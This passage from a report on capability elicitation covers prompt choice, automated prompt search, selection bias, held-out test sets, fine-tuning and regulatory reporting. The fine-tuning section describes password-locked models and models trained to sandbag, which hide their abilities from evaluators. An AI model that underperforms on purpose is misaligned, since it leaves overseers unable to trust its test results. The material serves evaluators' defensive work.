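| MedCalc-Bench | Best for each model | 27.0% | 34.7% | 7.7 points |

On MedCalc-Bench, progress looks about twice as large with HELM's prompt as with the best prompts. GPT-4o could have done much of the same reasoning eight months earlier if it had been prompted to. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

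A fixed prompt can also hide progress. A test that had kept the same worked examples since 2022 would make several newer reasoning models look worse than they are. A test without tools would miss most of the improvement in agents.

Published research can also create a false trend by testing old models. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. It measured how far each paper's best model was behind the best one available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and successive generations of a model family differ by about 12 points.

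For the 12,668 papers that the audit could place on this scale, the median gap was 10.45 points, or nearly one generation, and it grew by about 4 points a year, so someone who followed progress only through these papers would underestimate it. The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Most papers don't say when their tests took place, so the audit usually assumed they were run 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers that gave a date and had a model on the scale, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than most, so their gap may be smaller than usual.

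The audit calls this a publication elicitation gap, but the ECI figure depends only on which model the researchers chose, not on how they prompted it. Any loss from poor prompting is additional, and the papers rarely give enough detail to estimate it. The audit had access to the full text of 4,766 papers. Among those that tested a model capable of reasoning, only 21% reported whether reasoning was on. Among papers for which the applicable settings could be determined, only 1.2% reported all of them.

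No study described here measured all three errors directly, which would require running base models, chat models, reasoning models and agents from several years on the same tasks in all four styles. Sclar and colleagues and Mizrahi and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, and Aali and colleagues included only one reasoning model. Gringras tested models from February 2026, but on safety questions rather than difficult work. The evidence shows that changing the style can move a score by 10 to 30 points and sometimes reverse a ranking. It doesn't yet show how often a risk verdict on a current model would change.

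## How should an evaluation choose and report its elicitation?

An evaluator can give every model the same prompt, tools and settings, or search for the ones that get the best performance from each model. A fixed protocol is cheap and easy to repeat, and nobody can favour a model by working harder on it. But one prompt may suit some models' training better than others', which can change scores by 10 to 30 points. Tuning the setup for each model better measures what it can do within a given budget, but it costs more and depends on the evaluator's skill.

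*Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends using the same marking criteria and the same graders for every model's answers. It allows the prompt and settings to vary between models if the aim is to learn what each one can do, since a prompt that works badly on a model "tells you little about what that model could do" with a suitable one.

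### Leaderboards, thresholds and forecasts

A leaderboard needs scores that readers can compare. If readers will use ordinary prompts, a fixed ordinary prompt measures roughly the performance they will get. If they will tune a prompt for one product, the leaderboard can fix the tuning procedure instead of the prompt. Each model gets the same candidate prompts, the same questions to tune on and the same spending limit, and is scored with the candidate that works best. Publishing both scores would show how much each model's score depends on tuning.

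Testing a model against a safety threshold requires the strongest elicitation available, because an underestimate could lead a developer to clear a dangerous model. Elicitation methods also improve after the test, and METR has studied how large a "safety margin" evaluators should add to account for this. Suppose a model's best result on a set of dangerous tasks is 48%, the threshold is 60%, and better scaffolds have typically added 15 points within a year. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can clear the model for now and test it again as methods improve. If it plans to publish the weights, it should treat the model as already above the threshold, because it can't withdraw them later.

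A forecast has to separate better models from better elicitation. Let m₁ and m₂ be an old and a new model, and e₁ and e₂ the best methods available when each came out. Then

A(m₂, e₂) − A(m₁, e₁) = [A(m₂, e₂) − A(m₁, e₂)] + [A(m₁, e₂) − A(m₁, e₁)]

Suppose an old model scored 40% in 2024 and scores 52% with 2026 elicitation methods, while a new model scores 70% with the same methods. Of the 30-point gain, 18 points come from the model and 12 from elicitation. The old model needs its own prompt search with the newer methods, because a prompt written for a 2026 model may not suit it.

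AISI suggests that elicitation experiments could forecast later models' performance with few resources, using the best score elicited from today's models as the estimate. For example, step-by-step reasoning once needed a special prompt, but later models do it without one.

### A small set of styles

An evaluator can cover the main kinds of training with a few prompts. The evidence so far supports a starting set like this one.

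| Model | Start with | Then try |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A document that breaks off where the answer should begin | Worked examples; a prefilled opening |
| Chat model | A direct question in the developer's chat template, with room to reason | Marking criteria; examples of the output format |
| Reasoning model | The problem alone, at high reasoning effort | A fuller description of the task; several attempts |
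| Agent | A goal, limits and a stopping point, in a simple harness | The developer's harness; a note that the task can be done, if that is true |

Many products fit more than one row, so a model with an unknown training history should be tested with several of these. The table leaves out expert personas because they have rarely raised accuracy.

Testing in rounds reduces the number of attempts needed. Running four styles on all 90 tuning questions takes 360 attempts, while running all four on 30 questions and the best two on the other 60 takes 240. With 30 questions, each score has a standard error of up to 9 points, so a style that trails by only a few points should stay in.

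The evaluator should also read some of the failures before rejecting a style. AISI's checklist includes running a baseline and a pilot study, and detecting and fixing "egregious failures". METR likewise advises evaluators to correct failures that would be easy to fix, and acknowledges that this can go wrong in both directions. Suppose an agent completes 25 of 50 tasks, fails 10 because the harness cut off its output, and fails 5 because it misread the instructions. Repairing the harness could raise the score from 50% to as much as 70%. If the evaluator also explains the five misread tasks again, the score could reach 80%, but it may then overstate what the agent can do alone.

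### Letting a model write the prompts

Automated prompt search replaces some of the evaluator's guesswork. A program proposes a prompt, runs it on some questions and revises it. In two common tools, GEPA and TextGrad, a language model reads the failures and suggests changes.

*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trains an advisor model to write prompts for another model. The advisor, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, is given ten questions, the other model's answers and whether each answer was right. It then writes one prompt for all later questions. Its reward is the other model's accuracy on the same ten questions under the new prompt, so reinforcement learning favours prompts that work, whatever they look like.

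GPT-OSS-20B was the answering model during training. The researchers trained separate advisors on logic puzzles (Enigmata), varied reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) and plans for stacking blocks (PlanBench). They did not train any advisor on JustLogic, a test of deduction. The table gives GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy in per cent. Each figure is an average over ten prompts, except the one for the plain prompt.

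| Who wrote the prompt | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench | JustLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 | 48.4 |
| Trained advisor | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 53.0 to 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 |

An evaluator who used only the plain prompt would have underestimated GPT-OSS-20B by at least 17 points on Enigmata and 53 on PlanBench. No single prompt writer was best on every test. GEPA scored 65.5% on JustLogic, higher than every prompt writer in the table, but it had the advantage of choosing its prompt on a full validation set.

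Much of the gain may come from extra reasoning. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort and chose tests on which higher effort helped it a lot. One of the advisor's prompts tells the model to trace every step, check its answer and never guess. An evaluator could get some of the same benefit by raising the reasoning effort, so it makes sense to do that before searching for prompts. The same prompt also includes the instruction "Assume every problem is solvable", which is bad advice on a test where some problems aren't.

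The advisor's skill carried over unevenly to other models, even though it was given each model's own mistakes before writing advice. On Enigmata, it raised the score of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family, by an average of 12.3 points. GPT-5 nano gained only 1.2, while GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.7 and Gemma-4-26B lost 3.4. An advisor trained on one model seems to learn partly what works for that model, so using it on every model could bring back the bias of a single prompt. GEPA and TextGrad can avoid this problem by searching separately for each model, but a fair comparison still requires equal budgets.

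Singhal and colleagues also report the best of the ten prompts for some of these models. Gemma's best prompt scored 2.8 points above the plain prompt, even though the average was 3.4 points below it. GPT-5 nano's best prompt gained 8.5 points. They identified the best prompts by score on the test questions, so some of each gain is probably luck.

### Why the best of many prompts scores too high

Suppose an evaluator tries k prompts that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of p, on n questions each. The scores will still differ by chance. If the errors are independent, the best score will exceed p by about

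e_k √(p(1 − p) / n)

where e_k is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. With a true accuracy of 50%, the expected best scores are as follows.

| Prompts tried | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% |

On 100 questions, a developer who tried 100 prompts would appear almost 5 points better than an equally good rival who tried ten. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same questions and an easy set raises all their scores. If r is the correlation between the prompts' errors, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.5, trying ten prompts on 100 questions would add 5.4 points instead of 7.7.

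Evaluators should score the chosen prompt on questions that weren't used to choose it. The International Network's guide calls failure to do this one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators shouldn't look at the final set until tuning is over. If they change the prompt after seeing a disappointing result, the final set has become another tuning set.

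In the example with 100 questions, the evaluator might tune on 75 and score the winning prompt on the other 25. Its expected score is then the correct 50%, however many prompts it beat. But 25 questions give a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the split removes the bias and adds a lot of noise. With 1,000 questions, a final set of 250 has a standard error of about 3 points. The guide treats its percentages as a rule of thumb for this reason, and notes that a very large test doesn't need most of its questions for tuning.

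Tests of dangerous abilities are often small. One way to use every question for scoring is to divide the questions into four groups, choose a prompt using three, score it on the fourth, and repeat until each group has been used for scoring once. The average of the four scores measures how well the search procedure works rather than how well any single prompt works, since each round may produce a different prompt.

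The exploratory questions are too few to check reliably that results roughly match the developer's published scores. The guide recommends using them for this check because a provider may serve a model with faults such as a wrong chat template. Suppose a fault has cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%. The faulty model would get two or fewer of five questions right only 32% of the time, so the check would usually miss the fault. A few dozen questions from the tuning set would work much better.

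Different questions from the same benchmark can still share quirks that a prompt exploits. When METR measured how much its own elicitation helped, it used new tasks that it had not used while developing its scaffolds.

### Fine-tuning when prompts fail

If no prompt reveals an ability, the evaluator can train the model to show it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on their password-locked models, which hid their ability to write code, do mathematics, answer multiple-choice questions and critique faulty code.

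| What the evaluator has | What training recovered |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations of the task | Nearly everything, often from a few examples; multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, and critiques stayed below the full level |
| Demonstrations by a weaker model | More than the weaker model's ability, but often far less than the locked model's |
| Good demonstrations from one part of the task | Usually as much as demonstrations from the whole task, even when other parts had different passwords |
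| Demonstrations of a different task that was never locked | Little |
| A right-or-wrong check, and a model that sometimes succeeds | Most of the ability in code and critiques |
| A right-or-wrong check, and a model that almost never succeeds | Little or nothing, or only slow progress |

Adding more demonstrations couldn't make up for their poor quality. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the earlier model was weaker, Claude 3 may have learned to perform only at that model's level. The same problem arises when a model surpasses the people who write its demonstrations.

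The last two rows describe outcome-based reinforcement learning, which can fall short if the model doesn't explore.

The amount of training needed to recover a hidden ability also depends on how the model came to hide it. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as those locked by later fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested models trained to underperform on purpose. It likewise found fine-tuning on the affected tasks promising, but prompting could fail to reveal the deception, and training on unaffected tasks didn't help.

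These results support fine-tuning on the task the evaluator wants to measure, with the best demonstrations available. They don't show that fine-tuning will always work, because a password is a simple rule, and a model could hide an ability, or fail to show it, for more complicated reasons.

Fine-tuning can also teach a new ability, which would make the original model look more capable than it was. The number of examples helps to tell whether a gain comes from new learning or existing ability. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so if its programming improves a lot after one, the gain must come mostly from existing ability. A gain that takes 50,000 examples could easily be new learning. An evaluator can also give the same training to a model known to lack the ability and see whether it improves as much. The distinction matters less for a safety threshold if the people who might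 misuse the model could do the same training themselves.

### What official guidance asks for

METR (2024) published an early protocol for testing whether AI agents could cause harm by acting autonomously, and offered its elicitation guidelines for use in other capability tests. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete the recommended elicitation within a month.

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. The International Network's guide builds on the draft and adopts three of its aims for an evaluation: comparability, similarity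 to real use, and control of cost. These aims can conflict, and neither a leaderboard nor a safety test can fully meet all three. The Network's guide leaves open what an evaluator with little money should do first. It also largely leaves out agents, whose harnesses and tools make elicitation harder.

The strictest requirements are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI. Companies sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Those that sign commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", and the code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. Its examples of elicitation methods are test-time compute, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

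The code also sets two minimum standards. The elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could manage and how customers are likely to use the model, including their tools and scaffolds. These standards set the smallest acceptable value of the budget B defined earlier. A company that sells its model inside a coding agent can't meet the second standard by testing it in a chat window. But the code doesn't specify amounts of money, attempts or tokens, so two companies could make very different efforts and both claim to comply.

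A weaker test can let a provider avoid stronger tests. Under the code, a new model can count as "similarly safe" to an older one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks. The provider then doesn't need outside evaluators for the risk in question. Suppose the older model could reach 50% and the new one 65%, but the benchmark's prompt lowers their scores by 3 and 20 points. They would score 47% and 45%, so the more capable model would meet the benchmark condition. The code also requires a safety margin for measurement error and no known differences that would materially raise the risk, but an evaluator would have to suspect the prompt to set a large enough margin.

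### What developers report

Developers' system cards described elicitation unevenly in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' reports with the EU code's requirement. For five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud), it found no mention of elicitation methods for the models it examined. Readers couldn't tell whether these companies had done no elicitation or had done some without publishing it.

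Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported much more. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described revising prompts after studying failures, testing helpful-only versions, and giving the model tools and extended reasoning. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported using custom training, scaffolds and prompts, but didn't specify in its system card which evaluations used which technique. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts per problem in Gemini 2.5 Pro's cybersecurity tests.

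Anthropic reported results for five attempts on some biology questions, and OpenAI for twelve on some hacking challenges. The scores aren't directly comparable because the tests cover different subjects, but the number of attempts alone can have a very large effect. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on each attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 41% of the time, in twelve 72% of the time, and in fifty 99.5% of the time. Allowing fifty attempts may be realistic for an attacker who can freely check each result, but it makes little sense for someone who has only one chance.

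### What outside evaluators don't know

An outside evaluator usually has to choose prompts without knowing how the developer trained the model, and that knowledge can make a large difference. For one Olmo model, using the prompt from its reinforcement learning raised the score by 36 points. For models with planted behaviours, the best kind of questioning also depended on the training.

The EU code partly solves this. Evaluation teams should get the system prompt, "relevant training data", test sets and earlier results, as appropriate for the risk and the method. They should also get suitable access to the model, which can include its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, about the same as the month that METR allowed for a practised team. These terms also apply to outside evaluators.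 But "relevant" and "as appropriate" leave developers a lot of room to refuse, and they have commercial reasons to keep training data secret.

An evaluator could learn most of what it needs without seeing the data. A developer could disclose these facts about its training in a page or two:

- the chat templates, system prompts and answer formats it used in reinforcement learning
- the tools and harnesses in which agents practised
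- any instructions it added to contain bad behaviour, as in inoculation prompting
- whether the model trained on the benchmark or on close imitations of it.

The developer could also run its own best elicitation on the tuning questions and share the score. If the outside evaluator's elicitation scored 20 points lower on the same questions, the evaluator would know that its method had missed something. Matching scores would be weaker evidence that it had missed nothing, since both could have missed the same thing.

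The International Network's guide includes the model version, provider, prompts and settings in its list of what evaluators should record, but not what they know about the model's training. Recording this too would help readers judge a low score, because a model's failure is better evidence of inability if evaluators used its training formats to guide their search for prompts than if they guessed blindly.

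### What a report should disclose

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it afterwards. Before searching for a prompt, an evaluator can register the search's budget, the kinds of prompt it will include, the rule for choosing a winner and the questions reserved for the final score. The winning prompt can't be registered because only the search will find it. Registering the search prevents an evaluator from stopping it as soon as the result looks convenient.

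The report should then state:

- **Purpose and budget:** what decision the score will inform, whose efforts the elicitation is meant to match, and how much money, time and computing it took.
- **Model:** the exact version, the provider, the dates of the test, and whether safeguards were on.
- **Final elicitation:** the full prompts, chat template, examples, tools and scaffold, and any fine-tuning.
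- **Settings:** reasoning effort, temperature, token limits, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator combined them.
- **Search:** every style and method tried, including the failures, and which questions served for tuning.
- **Scores:** the result of a plain fixed prompt next to the best result on unseen questions, both with margins of error.
- **Problems:** refusals, answers in the wrong format, cheating, and signs that the model recognised the test.
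- **Training history:** what the evaluator knew about the model's training, and what it asked for but didn't get.
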